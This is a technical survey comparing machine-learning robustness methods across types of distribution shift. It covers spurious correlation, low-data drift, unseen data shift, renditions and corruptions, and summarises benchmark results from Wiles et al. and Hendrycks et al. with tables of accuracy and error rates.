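# Comparisons of robustness methods across types of distribution shift

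## Distribution shift and the methods meant to withstand it

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a machine-learning model's training data and that of the data it is later tested or used on. A distribution describes how common different examples are. Standard training assumes that the two distributions are the same. In practice, cameras, hospitals, seasons and users change, and a model that did well in development can then make many more mistakes.

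Camelyon17, a well-studied case from medical imaging, is a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from breast-cancer patients. The task is to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes the version that most researchers use: 302,436 training patches from three hospitals, a test set of 33,560 other patches from the same slides, and a second test set of 85,054 patches from a hospital that supplied no training data. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts like this one, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary image classifiers on patches from the three hospitals. The classifiers reached 93.2% accuracy on new patches from those hospitals and 70.3% on patches from the other one. Half the patches in each test set contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%.

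In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new data from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from a shifted distribution. The ID/OOD gap is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, which is 22.9 percentage points on this dataset. ID and OOD accuracy varied a good deal between training runs, with standard deviations of 5.2 and 6.4 points, so a difference of a point or two between methods here is weak evidence that one is better.

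Koh and colleagues trained these classifiers by empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary procedure and the usual baseline in the field. Given n training examples, each with an input x and a correct label y, ERM looks for the model f that makes the average loss

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where the loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. As Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, explain, the case for ERM rests on the assumption that test examples come from the training distribution. Nothing in the formula separates a feature that will still be informative elsewhere from one that happens to work in the training set. If the colour of a tissue stain helps to lower the average, a model trained by ERM will tend to use it.

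### Five kinds of shift

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes every example by its attributes, such as shape, colour or hospital of origin. One attribute is the label the model must predict, and the others are nuisance attributes, which should not affect the prediction. Spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen data shift are all changes in how often attribute values, or combinations of them, occur.

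In a spurious correlation, a nuisance attribute is correlated with the label in training but not in testing. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an example called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds in the training set appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained with ERM classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

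In low-data drift, some attribute values are rare in training but common in testing. Wiles and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where a training set may contain few images of people from some ethnic groups.

In unseen data shift, some attribute values are absent from training but present in testing, like the additional hospital in Camelyon17. Wiles and colleagues require the training data to cover at least two values of the attribute, because a model trained on images from only one hospital cannot learn to ignore differences between hospitals.

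Rendition shift is a change from photographs to drawings, paintings, toys and other depictions of the same objects. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced the main test of it, ImageNet-R, which holds 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out paintings and drawings, and ImageNet-R collects the kinds of images they excluded. A ResNet-50 identified 92.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs in those 200 classes but 36.1% of the renditions.

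Corruption shift is degradation of the image itself, such as noise, blur, fog or compression. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 artificial corruptions to ImageNet test images at five levels of severity. Most of the corruptions have everyday causes. Gaussian noise appears in poor light, motion blur when a camera moves quickly, and frost when ice crystals form on a lens.

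Real cases often combine these types of shift. A new hospital may use an unfamiliar stain and a blurrier scanner, and see a different proportion of sick patients.

### Reading the ID/OOD gap

A large gap can overstate the effect of the shift, because the new data may be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a dataset for detecting wheat heads in field photographs, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are harder to detect whatever data the model was trained on. Where the data allowed, they therefore trained a second model on a mixture of both distributions and tested it on the shifted data. On the wheat images, this model scored 63.3%, against 49.6% for the model trained without test-region data, so difficulty cannot explain most of the drop. Their headline figures for Camelyon17 lack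 this control, so its 22.9-point gap may partly reflect differences in difficulty between hospitals.

A small gap can mislead as well. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares two hypothetical models. Under a shift, model A's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and model B's from 90% to 76%. A has a much smaller gap (5 points against 14), but B makes fewer mistakes on the shifted data. Adhikarla and colleagues define robustness as consistency between training and test performance, and they explicitly accept that a model that performs badly on both can still count as robust.

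Real models can also have a smaller ID/OOD gap despite lower OOD accuracy. Adversarial training exposes a network to small image changes computed to mislead it. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on renditions, its ID/OOD gap was 43.5 points, against 56.0 for the ordinary network. The gap was smaller only because accuracy on ordinary photographs (ID) was much lower, at 74.9% against 92.1%. Accuracy on renditions (OOD) was also lower, at 31.4% against 36.1%.

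Taori and colleagues propose two measures to guard against such errors. Effective robustness is OOD accuracy minus β(ID accuracy), where β is the OOD accuracy that standard models with the same ID accuracy typically reach. Relative robustness is a model's OOD accuracy with the method minus its OOD accuracy without it. They want both to be positive, since a method can give a model positive effective robustness while lowering its OOD accuracy. Someone using a model on shifted data should look at OOD accuracy first, because the gap between ID and OOD accuracy is mainly useful for diagnosing where the errors come from.

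### What each family of methods assumes

Most proposed remedies fall into a few families, and each depends on a different guess about the shift to come.

Heuristic augmentation adds training images altered by hand-chosen transformations, such as crops, flips, colour changes, or AugMix, which chains simple operations at random. It assumes that the transformations resemble the shift the model will face. Random colour changes should help with a new stain or camera, but there is little reason to expect them to help with unfamiliar buildings in another country.

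Learned augmentation replaces the hand-chosen transformation with a generative model trained to change a chosen attribute, for instance to redraw a tissue image with another hospital's staining. This requires training data labeled for that attribute and a generator that leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

Pretraining means training a model on a large general dataset before adapting it to the task. The assumption is that features learned from the general data remain useful after the shift, perhaps because those data already contained similar variation. Another approach is to choose a different architecture, such as a larger network or one with attention layers that relate distant parts of an image. The assumption here is vaguer: the network's structure will favour features that carry over, with no particular shift specified.

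Domain-generalization algorithms use training data from several environments, such as several hospitals, and change the training objective so that the model relies on features that hold across all of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that, without data from a new environment, these algorithms have to assume that some regularity shared by the training environments also holds there. The algorithms differ in which regularity they assume.

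Reweighting methods give more weight in training to rare or badly predicted groups. Group DRO, the version that Sagawa and colleagues studied, minimizes the loss on the group where it is highest and requires a group label for every training example. Other versions give more weight to examples with a high loss. All of these methods need training examples from the groups that matter in use, because they can only increase the influence of examples already in the data, such as 56 waterbirds on land.

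### Conflicting claims by 2020

Given such different assumptions, uneven results are unsurprising. But researchers usually tested a method on the shift that had motivated it and then drew conclusions about robustness in general.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, traced the fragility of standard networks to their reliance on texture. These networks tended to classify a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant. The researchers then repainted the ImageNet training images in the styles of random paintings, which made shape a more reliable clue than texture. On images with conflicting cues, the share of a ResNet-50's correct answers that followed shape rose from 22% to 81%. The network also became more robust to almost every image distortion they tried except blur, so the、method did not help with every distortion even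 within corruption shift.

Hendrycks and Dietterich nevertheless expected progress on ImageNet-C to indicate general gains in robustness, because its corruptions were so many and varied. Taori and colleagues disputed this after evaluating 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They found little or no transfer of robustness from artificial shifts to natural ones, which they tested with unmodified images such as a second ImageNet test set, objects in unusual scenes and video frames. Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the main method that improved robustness to natural shifts, though it did not always help. Later the same year, Hendrycks and colleagues reported nearly the opposite for renditions. Several augmentations raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, also a set of unmodified images, while pretraining on about ten times more labelled data barely did.

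Algorithms built around environments and groups had a similar history. Sagawa and colleagues added strong regularization to Group DRO to stop the network from fitting its training data perfectly, which improved worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points on three datasets. Koh and colleagues tested Group DRO on the WILDS datasets. It raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0% in detecting toxic comments, where every demographic group in the test data also appeared in training. But on animal photographs from new camera locations, it lowered macro F1 (an average over species that counts rare ones as much as common ones) from 31.0 to 23.9.

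Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that some reported gains were artefacts of how researchers ran the comparison. Researchers had tested domain generalization methods on different datasets and networks, and many had not explained how they chose among trained models and settings (model selection). Some may have used test data to choose. After training 45,900 networks under the same rules, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the specialized algorithms. On PACS, which mixes photographs with cartoons and other stylized pictures, their ERM averaged 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result they listed.

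Hendrycks and colleagues blamed the disagreement largely on a wish to treat one benchmark as more important than the rest. That fits much of the earlier work but is a little unfair to Taori and colleagues, whose survey was very broad. Their problem was more that the shifts they called "natural" covered a limited range and included no renditions, so a claim about natural shifts in general could fail on a new natural dataset.

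### One question, three possible answers

Someone choosing a method needs to know whether the one that works best on one shift also works best on the others. Three possible answers are easy to confuse.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison counts against specialized training objectives but leaves open how much augmentation or a better network contributes. On all the datasets except simple digit images, their ERM baseline started from a ResNet-50 and already used random crops, flips and colour changes. The comparison is therefore too narrow to show that no method reliably beats well-tuned ERM anywhere, as readers sometimes conclude, though that could still be true.

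After comparing 19 methods, Wiles and colleagues concluded that some methods help, but the best one depends on the shift. This can be harmless if every method still improves on ERM, but a method that helps on one shift can also make performance worse on another. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a method improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

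The method that is best overall may not be best for every shift. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the most recent large comparison, evaluated 26 algorithms and more than 100,000 models. It found that a model that improves on one shift tends to do well on others, and that heuristic augmentation was best overall. Another method could still be better for a particular shift. Suppose method A adds 10 points of OOD accuracy on blurred images and 1 point at a new hospital, while method B adds 2 and 6. Both methods help on both shifts, and A has the higher average gain (5.5 points against 4), but the hospital should still choose B.

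## Shifts built from labelled attributes: 19 methods compared

Methods are hard to compare across shifts when every dataset comes with its own shift. In WILDS, for example, some datasets have test domains, such as regions or hospitals, that are absent from training, while others have the same domains in training and testing but in different proportions. If a method helps on one dataset and hurts on another, the cause could be the shift, the task or the kind of data.

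Wiles and colleagues at DeepMind got around this by building several shifts from the same images. Their study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022, uses datasets in which each image has labels for several attributes. By choosing which combinations of attribute values went into the training set, they could give the same dataset a spurious correlation, a low-data drift or an unseen data shift. They could also set how severe the shift was.

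### What changes between training and testing

Let x be an image, y the label to predict, a one nuisance attribute, and A the full list of attributes, including y and a. Wiles and colleagues suppose that hidden factors z give rise to both the attributes and the image. For a picture of a red heart, z would include the outline, position and colour that determine the pixels as well as the descriptions "heart" and "red". Given z, the image and the attributes are independent, so

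p(A, x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(A | z) p(z) dz

By Bayes' rule, p(A | z) p(z) equals p(A) p(z | A). Since p(A) does not depend on z, it can move outside the integral:

p(A, x) = p(A) ∫ p(x | z) p(z | A) dz = p(A) p(x | A)

Here p(A) is how common each combination of attribute values is, and p(x | A) describes what images with those values look like. Any joint distribution splits in this way, so the formula alone rules nothing out. The real assumption is that p(A) differs between training and testing while p(x | A) stays the same:

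p_train(A, x) = p_train(A) p(x | A)

p_test(A, x) = p_test(A) p(x | A)

Red hearts in the test set then look like red hearts in the training set, but there may be more or fewer of them.

This assumption is less restrictive than it seems, because the list of attributes can be as long as necessary. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the images that go with "tumour" and "this hospital" may change, which would violate the assumption, but adding "scanner" to the list restores it. In practice, a method that needs attribute labels cannot use the longer list if nobody recorded which scanner produced which image.

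### The three shifts on coloured shapes

Wiles and colleagues illustrate the shifts with dSprites, a set of pictures of ellipses, hearts and squares that vary in size, position and orientation. They coloured each shape red, green or blue, which gives nine combinations of shape and colour. Shape is the label and colour is the nuisance attribute.

Their test distribution is uniform, so every combination of attribute values is equally common. With K attributes, where attribute k can take n_k values, each combination has probability

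p_test(A) = 1 / (n₁ × n₂ × … × n_K)

For the coloured shapes this is 1/9, or 11.1% of test images per combination.

In a spurious correlation, one attribute carries information about another in training, even after taking all other attributes into account. With only a label and one nuisance attribute, the condition is that for some pairs of values

p_train(a | y) > p_train(a)

whereas in testing the two sides are equal. Suppose that most ellipses are red, most hearts green and most squares blue. The training set might then have these percentages:

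| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | 31.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Heart | 1.0 | 31.3 | 1.0 |
| Square | 1.0 | 1.0 | 31.3 |

In the training set, a third of all images are red, but 94% of ellipses are. A network that used only colour would get 94% of training images right and 33.3% of test images. Counting shapes and colours separately would not reveal this link, because each shape and each colour is exactly as common in the training set as in the test set.

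In low-data drift, some value v of the nuisance attribute is much rarer in training than in testing:

p_train(a = v) ≪ p_test(a = v)

If blue is the rare colour, the percentages might be:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | 16.2 | 16.2 | 1.0 |
| Heart | 16.2 | 16.2 | 1.0 |
| Square | 16.2 | 16.2 | 1.0 |

Blue accounts for 3% of training images and a third of test images. Colour does not help predict shape, so training does not encourage the network to use it as a shortcut. The difficulty is that the network has few blue examples to learn from.

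In unseen data shift, the value does not occur in training at all:

p_train(a = v) = 0 and p_test(a = v) > 0

At least two other values must still occur in training. With blue missing, the percentages are:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | 16.7 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Heart | 16.7 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Square | 16.7 | 16.7 | 0 |

Wiles and colleagues chose these shifts because together they can describe any change in two attributes. The joint probability p(y, a) is the product of p(y | a) and p(a). Spurious correlation changes p(y | a), while low-data drift and unseen data shift change p(a). The requirement of two training values excludes some familiar cases. If a training set contains only sharp photographs, sharpness has a single value, so a test on blurred images does not count as an unseen data shift in this sense. Neither does a test on drawings after training only on photographs.

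### What the formula implies for methods

If only p(A) has changed, there is a direct correction. Weighted resampling draws each training image with a probability proportional to

W(A) = p(A) / p_train(A)

where p(A) is the distribution one would like to have, here the uniform one. In the low-data table, a blue image gets a weight of about 11 and a red or green one about 0.7, after which all nine combinations are equally common. But this only shows the network the same blue images more often. With no blue images at all, the formula divides by zero and resampling can do nothing.

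Augmentation can go further, because p(x | A) is the same everywhere. Someone who could learn it from the training data could generate images with whatever combination of attributes was missing. Wiles and colleagues write the resulting training distribution as

p_aug = (1 − α) p_reweight + α p̂(x | A) p(A)

where p_reweight is the resampled training set, p̂(x | A) is the learned approximation, and α is the share of generated images. In these terms, heuristic augmentation is a hand-made guess at p(x | A), and its value depends on how good the guess is. Learned augmentation depends on the quality of the generator.

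Another approach is to learn a representation of the hidden factors z and train a classifier on it. If the representation captures shape separately from colour, the proportions of colours in the training set should matter much less. Pretraining is one attempt at this. Domain-generalization algorithms are similarly designed to make the representation independent of the nuisance attribute.

These arguments give reasons why a method might work, but none guarantees anything about a real network trained on a limited number of images. The experiments test whether the methods work in such networks.

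### Datasets and severity

The team used six image datasets. For each they picked a label and a nuisance attribute, and chose some values of the nuisance attribute to make rare or remove:

| Dataset | Images | Label (number of values) | Nuisance attribute (number of values) | Rare or unseen values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Simple coloured shapes | Shape (3) | Colour (3) | 1 |
| MPI3D | Objects on a robotic arm | Shape (6) | Object colour (6) | 4 |
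| Shapes3D | Objects in a synthetic room | Shape (4) | Object colour (10) | 8 |
| SmallNORB | Toys | Category (5) | Horizontal viewing angle (18) | 14 |
| Camelyon17 | Lymph-node tissue | Tumour or none (2) | Hospital (5) | 2 |
| iWildCam | Animals at camera traps | Animal (186) | Camera location (324) | Locations outside the WILDS training set |

Wiles and colleagues used lighting instead of viewing angle for the spurious correlation on SmallNORB. They call the first four datasets synthetic, which is a little loose, since MPI3D consists of real images. In all four, the images are small and someone controlled every attribute when making them. Camelyon17 and iWildCam come from WILDS and are the only two with data from actual use.

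A number N sets the severity of the shift. For a spurious correlation, the training set contains all the images that fit the correlation plus N images from the uncorrelated distribution. N must be at least 1, because if every ellipse were red and every red shape an ellipse, the data would fit both the task of recognising ellipses and the task of recognising redness. For low-data drift, the training set contains every image with the common values and N images with the rare ones. Setting N to zero turns this into an unseen data shift. Google DeepMind's *distribution shift framework*, the code released with the study, uses nine values of N from 1 to 10,000.

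The real datasets needed more preparation. To create a spurious correlation in Camelyon17, the team took tumour-free tissue from three hospitals and tumour tissue from the other two, so that a network could do well in training by recognising the hospital. In iWildCam, they paired each animal with the location where it appeared most often. For the unseen data shift, they kept the WILDS split, whose test images come from new hospitals and camera locations.

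### The 19 methods

Five of the methods are architectures: ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers, a vision transformer (ViT) and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The ViT uses attention to relate patches of an image, while the MLP has no structure designed for images.

Four of the 19 methods are forms of heuristic augmentation. "ImageNet augmentation", the standard augmentation for the ImageNet dataset, consists of random crops and colour jitter (random changes to the colours). AugMix, RandAugment and AutoAugment combine operations from larger sets.

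The one learned augmentation is called CycleGAN, after a method for translating images from one style to another. Since most of the nuisance attributes have more than two values, the team used the related StarGAN, in which a single generator takes an image and the desired attribute value. They trained the generator to preserve the image's content, produce the requested value and make the result look real. They then gave every training image a random new value of the nuisance attribute, kept its label, and trained the classifier only on the altered images.

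Five of the 19 methods are domain-generalization algorithms: IRM, DeepCORAL, domain MixUp, DANN and SagNet. DANN matters most for the results. It trains a second network to predict the nuisance attribute from the main network's internal representation, and trains the main network to make that prediction fail while still predicting the label.

Two methods, JTT and BN-Adapt, are "adaptive". JTT is a reweighting method that trains a model, finds the examples the model handles worst, and trains again with more weight on them. BN-Adapt adjusts a network's normalization statistics separately for each attribute value.

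The last two, pretraining on ImageNet and a β-VAE, are forms of representation learning. A β-VAE learns to compress images without labels and is meant to encode separate attributes in separate variables.

### Training and model selection

All methods that were not themselves architectures used a ResNet-18 on the four synthetic datasets and a ResNet-50 on the two real ones. The team repeated every setting with five random seeds and, for spurious correlation and low-data drift, drew a different set of N images each time. They trained more than 85,000 models in total.

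The ResNet baseline is stronger than plain ERM because it includes weighted resampling. In the released code, which covers three of the synthetic datasets, half of each training batch comes from the common part of the data and half from the N additional images. With N = 10, a batch of 128 and 100,000 training steps, each of the ten rare images could appear about 640,000 times in training. The network would have ample opportunity to memorise them but little chance to learn what other blue shapes look like. Under spurious correlation, an even split also weakens the correlation without removing it. On dSprites, about two-thirds of the red images sampled in training would still be ellipses.

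Wiles and colleagues tuned the methods only lightly. For most methods, they tried three learning rates. IRM, DeepCORAL and DANN also had four possible penalty strengths, and CycleGAN and the β-VAE had other settings to search, but limited computing kept each search to at most eight models per seed. The researchers fixed some influential settings in advance, such as the factor of 20 by which JTT increases the weight of difficult examples. They do not claim to have found each method's best possible result, and a method that needs careful tuning may come out worse than it should.

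The two versions of the paper differ on model selection. According to the preprint, the team selected models by their accuracy on in-distribution validation data. The conference version by Wiles and colleagues describes a validation set with the same distribution as the test set. The released code matches the conference version, at least for dSprites, where the validation images come in all three colours even when the training set has no blue. If the conference version is correct, model selection used information about the test distribution. This was true for every method, so the ranking may still be fair, but the accuracies are probably higher than one could expect without such validation data. For the unseen data shift on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, both versions report using the separate out-of-distribution validation set that WILDS provides, and Wiles and colleagues saw similar relative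 performance when they used in-distribution validation data instead.

### Results by shift

Under spurious correlation, CycleGAN augmentation was consistently the best method on average across datasets. ImageNet augmentation and ImageNet pretraining also consistently improved on the ResNet baseline.

CycleGAN's strong result makes sense given the first table, where six of the nine cells are nearly empty. CycleGAN fills them by recolouring images, for example by turning red ellipses green or blue. If the generator worked perfectly, every shape would appear equally often in every colour, and colour would be useless for prediction. This is hard because the generator has to learn to change colour without changing shape from data in which the two mostly go together. The result suggests that it often managed this, at least on the simpler images.

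Under low-data drift, pretraining was consistently best. CycleGAN, ImageNet augmentation and most of the domain-generalization algorithms also helped, but less. A plausible explanation is that a pretrained network starts with features learned from a large outside collection, while a generator has to learn from the same few blue images, which contain little information about how blue shapes vary. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the pretrained features may already be insensitive to changes in scale, position and colour.

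For the unseen data shift, the team ranked the 19 methods on each dataset and seed and compared the median ranks. Pretraining and ImageNet augmentation did best. DANN, CycleGAN and the other heuristic augmentations also ranked well. CycleGAN can only help indirectly here, because it cannot generate attribute values that are missing from its training data. For example, if blue is missing, CycleGAN can still swap red and green, which can teach the classifier to ignore those two colours. The classifier may or may not then ignore blue as well.

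Either CycleGAN or pretraining performs best, depending on the shift, but both improve on the baseline in every case. This variation in ranking is a much milder inconsistency than if the best method for one shift did harm on another. JTT and BN-Adapt did not consistently beat the baseline, and the domain-generalization algorithms rarely did much better than heuristic augmentation.

Wiles and colleagues also varied two conditions within low-data drift. In one experiment, they replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones to simulate careless or disagreeing annotators. The methods still ranked in roughly the same order. In the other, they shrank the whole training set while keeping the rare images at one in a thousand. Heuristic augmentation did poorly on small training sets, whereas pretraining and learned augmentation still did well. The choice of method can therefore depend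 on the amount of data, even when the type of shift stays the same.

### Results on individual datasets

The averages don't show how much the results differ between datasets. Pretraining was the best method for the unseen data shift on the synthetic datasets, but not on either of the real ones. Heuristic augmentation or DANN did best on Camelyon17, while ViT and the MLP did best on iWildCam.

Four of the six datasets are synthetic, so a method can do very well overall without being the best choice for any real-world data, as happened with pretraining under unseen data shift. On Camelyon17, pretraining was weak on new hospitals and also failed to help when the team correlated tumours with hospitals.

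The iWildCam result is odd. ViT was the largest network in the study, with 85.7 million parameters, and the MLP was the smallest, with 3.3 million. ViT was also the hardest to train and did best on no other dataset. Wiles and colleagues found no general relation between a network's size and its robustness, and it would be unwise to conclude that an MLP is the right choice for wildlife cameras. The measure may explain part of the result. Wiles and colleagues scored models by the percentage of images classified correctly, which gives common animals most of the influence, while Koh and colleagues used macro F1 on the same dataset so that rare species would count equally. A network that was good at recognising a few common classes could score better on accuracy than on macro F1.

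The effects of an augmentation's individual components also varied by dataset. Colour jitter was essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D but lowered accuracy on Camelyon17. These results suggest that the type of shift alone doesn't determine the best method. Camelyon17, iWildCam and Shapes3D can all have an unseen data shift, yet they favour different methods. Choosing a method also requires knowing which attribute is changing and how it appears in the images.

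### Exchanging the label and the attribute

In the main experiments on dSprites, networks learned to recognise shapes in two colours and then had to recognise them in a third. In a small additional experiment, Wiles and colleagues reversed the roles, training networks to name the colours of some shapes and testing them on shapes they had never seen. The dataset was the same and the shift was again an unseen data shift, but this time every method was almost perfectly accurate.

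The formal condition is the same for both tasks, since it concerns only the proportions p(A). The difference must come from what the attributes look like, p(x | A). To name a colour, a network needs only to find a bright pixel and identify its colour channel, and a new outline does not interfere with that.

Recognising a shape in a new colour can be much harder for a network than for a person. In Google DeepMind's code, red shapes have values only in the red channel, green shapes only in the green channel and blue shapes only in the blue channel. If training contains no blue, the blue channel is always zero, so the weights that connect it to the first layer of an ordinary ResNet receive no training signal and keep their random starting values. Blue shapes in the test set then enter the network entirely through these untrained weights.

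If this is the main obstacle, it could also explain why pretraining succeeds on dSprites, since a network trained on ImageNet has already learned to use all three channels. That advantage would be fairly specific to this dataset, and there is little reason to expect it when the new attribute value is a hospital. The team did not test this explanation against others.

### How far the results reach

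Wiles and colleagues concluded that robustness methods have made progress. They found that several methods beat ERM, often by a large margin, and described pretraining and learned augmentation as useful across many shifts and datasets.

This result conflicts less with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's than Wiles and colleagues suggest. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include crops and colour changes in their ERM baseline, while Wiles and colleagues count them as a separate method that improves on ERM. On the algorithms both groups set out to test, their findings are fairly close. Wiles and colleagues saw some gains, most often from DANN, but called them limited.

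The size of the gains is harder to judge than their direction. The full results are in bar charts, and the summary for spurious correlation and low-data drift averages percentage changes over very different datasets. How much a method can gain depends partly on how many attribute values the team held back. In an extreme case, a network might be perfect on familiar colours and guess at random on unfamiliar ones. On dSprites, where one colour in three is unfamiliar and there are three shapes, it would score 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 77.8%. On Shapes3D, where eight colours in ten are unfamiliar and there are four shapes, it would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%. A method that fully corrected this failure would gain 22.2 points on dSprites and 60 on Shapes3D. The median ranks for unseen data shift avoid this problem, but they don't distinguish narrow margins from wide ones.

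Image resizing may also account for some of the improvement seen with pretraining. The team resized images to 224 by 224 pixels for the pretrained network, which meant enlarging those from dSprites, MPI3D and Shapes3D from 64 by 64. Enlarging an image adds no information, but it changes how much detail a network's layers can preserve.

Each experiment varies the relationship between the label and only one nuisance attribute. A new hospital may differ in its stain, scanner and patients all at once, and a method that copes with each change separately may not cope with all of them together. Jeon and colleagues later extended the approach to several simultaneous shifts.

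Using a uniform test distribution also reflects a choice about which cases matter. On iWildCam the distribution cannot be exactly uniform, because many animals never appear at many of the locations. On other datasets, it gives rare cases far more weight than they may have in use. For example, if blue shapes make up 3% of images in use, as in the low-data table, a method that raises accuracy on them from 40% to 90% adds 16.7 points to overall accuracy on the uniform test set but only 1.5 points in use. The larger figure may be closer to what a hospital cares about if the 3% are patients from a small ethnic group, while the smaller figure is closer if they are images from a camera about to go out of service.

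## Renditions, corruptions, storefronts and clothing photographs: four remedies compared

Hendrycks and colleagues tested how well networks trained only on sharp photographs handle drawings and blurred images, two shifts that Wiles and colleagues did not study. They also tested changes of country, camera and viewpoint. For the final version of their study, published at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2021, they collected four new datasets and compared four remedies: larger models, self-attention, diverse augmentation and pretraining. None helped on every shift.

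### How the datasets were made

Most earlier collections of naturally shifted images changed several things at once. If a method fails on test photographs from another country, year and camera, nobody can tell which change was responsible. For two of the new datasets, StreetView StoreFronts and DeepFashion Remixed, Hendrycks and colleagues avoided this problem by using information recorded with each image. They held the recorded properties fixed in the training set and changed them one at a time in the test sets.

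StreetView StoreFronts consists of pictures of businesses, which an object-detection model cropped out of Google Street View. A network has to sort them into 20 types, such as bakery, bank or pharmacy. The 200,000 training images all date from 2019, come from the United States, Mexico or Canada, and were taken with a new camera system. One test set matches these conditions. Four others, with roughly 10,000 images each, change one condition apiece. One has images from 2018, one from 2017, one from an older camera, and one from France.

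DeepFashion Remixed rearranges DeepFashion2, a collection of clothing photographs. Its 48,000 training images show garments at medium size, partly hidden, from the side or back, and without zoom. Each of its eight test sets changes one of these properties, for example by showing smaller garments or clothes that nobody is wearing. An image can contain several garments, so the network may have to give it more than one label.

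ImageNet-R and Real Blurry Images have no training sets because they test networks trained on ImageNet. For ImageNet-R, the team searched Flickr for object names combined with words such as "cartoon", "origami" or "tattoo". Paid annotators picked out the correct images, and graduate students checked them again. The team kept to 200 classes partly because renditions of some objects are scarce (strawberries were easier to find than radiators), and partly so that annotators would not have to tell a drawing of a Norwich terrier from one of a Norfolk terrier. For Real Blurry Images, the team added "blurry" to the search and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The dataset serves as a check on ImageNet-C, where the blur is artificial.

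Changing one recorded property narrows down the cause of a failure but doesn't fully isolate it. A French storefront differs from one in another country in its architecture and design, and presumably in the language of its sign. ImageNet-R offers even less control, since a drawing can differ from a photograph in texture, colour and background at once.

### The four remedies

Most of the experiments start from a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million parameters. The main larger model is a ResNet-152, with about 60 million. For self-attention, Hendrycks and colleagues added one of two modules, CBAM or SE. For pretraining, they used ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million labelled images in 21,000 classes, roughly ten times as many images as the standard ImageNet training set.

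Diverse augmentation covers three methods: AugMix, Style Transfer (the repainting that Geirhos and colleagues had used against texture bias) and DeepAugment, which was new. DeepAugment works as follows:

1. Take a network that turns one image into another. Hendrycks and colleagues used two, one built to compress images and one built to increase their resolution.
2. Damage the network at random, for instance by setting some of its weights to zero, reversing their sign or altering the signals between its layers.
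3. Pass a training image through the damaged network, which returns a distorted picture of the same object.
4. Repeat this for the whole training set with each network, and train the classifier on the original images and both distorted copies, keeping the original labels.

DeepAugment is closer to heuristic augmentation than to learned augmentation because its networks, though trained, were not trained to change a chosen attribute. Their training made little difference to the classifier's error on renditions. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced them with small, randomly weighted networks in a variant called Noise2Net, the error was 57.6%, compared with 57.8% with the trained networks.

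For comparison, the team also tested adversarial training and speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random number close to one.

### Renditions

Hendrycks and colleagues report these error rates on ordinary photographs and on renditions of the same 200 classes. The last column is the ID/OOD gap.

| Network | Renditions (%) | Photographs (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2 | 8.0 | 45.2 |
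| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 57.8 | 7.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet-50 with Style Transfer | 58.5 | 8.9 | 49.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 58.7 | 6.8 | 51.9 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 58.9 | 7.1 | 51.8 |
| ResNet-50 with speckle noise | 62.1 | 8.1 | 54.0 |
| ResNet-50 with ImageNet-21K pretraining | 62.8 | 7.0 | 55.8 |
| ResNet-50 with self-attention (CBAM) | 63.2 | 7.0 | 56.2 |
| ResNet-50 alone | 63.9 | 7.9 | 56.0 |
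| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 68.6 | 25.1 | 43.5 |

Diverse augmentation and the larger network clearly helped. DeepAugment lowered the error on renditions by 6.1 points and AugMix by 5.0. Together they lowered it by 10.7, so they seem to correct largely different mistakes. The improvement is specific to the shift, because the error on photographs barely changed (8.0% against 7.9%).

Pretraining lowered the error on renditions by only 1.1 points. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside a much larger gain from pretraining on Instagram images because Instagram has many renditions, so that network may already have trained on similar images.

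Self-attention made almost no difference to the ResNet-50 and did some harm in larger networks. Adding SE modules to a ResNet-152 raised its error on renditions from 58.7% to 60.0%, though its error on photographs fell slightly. The same happened with a ResNet-101 and a ResNeXt-101, a related design.

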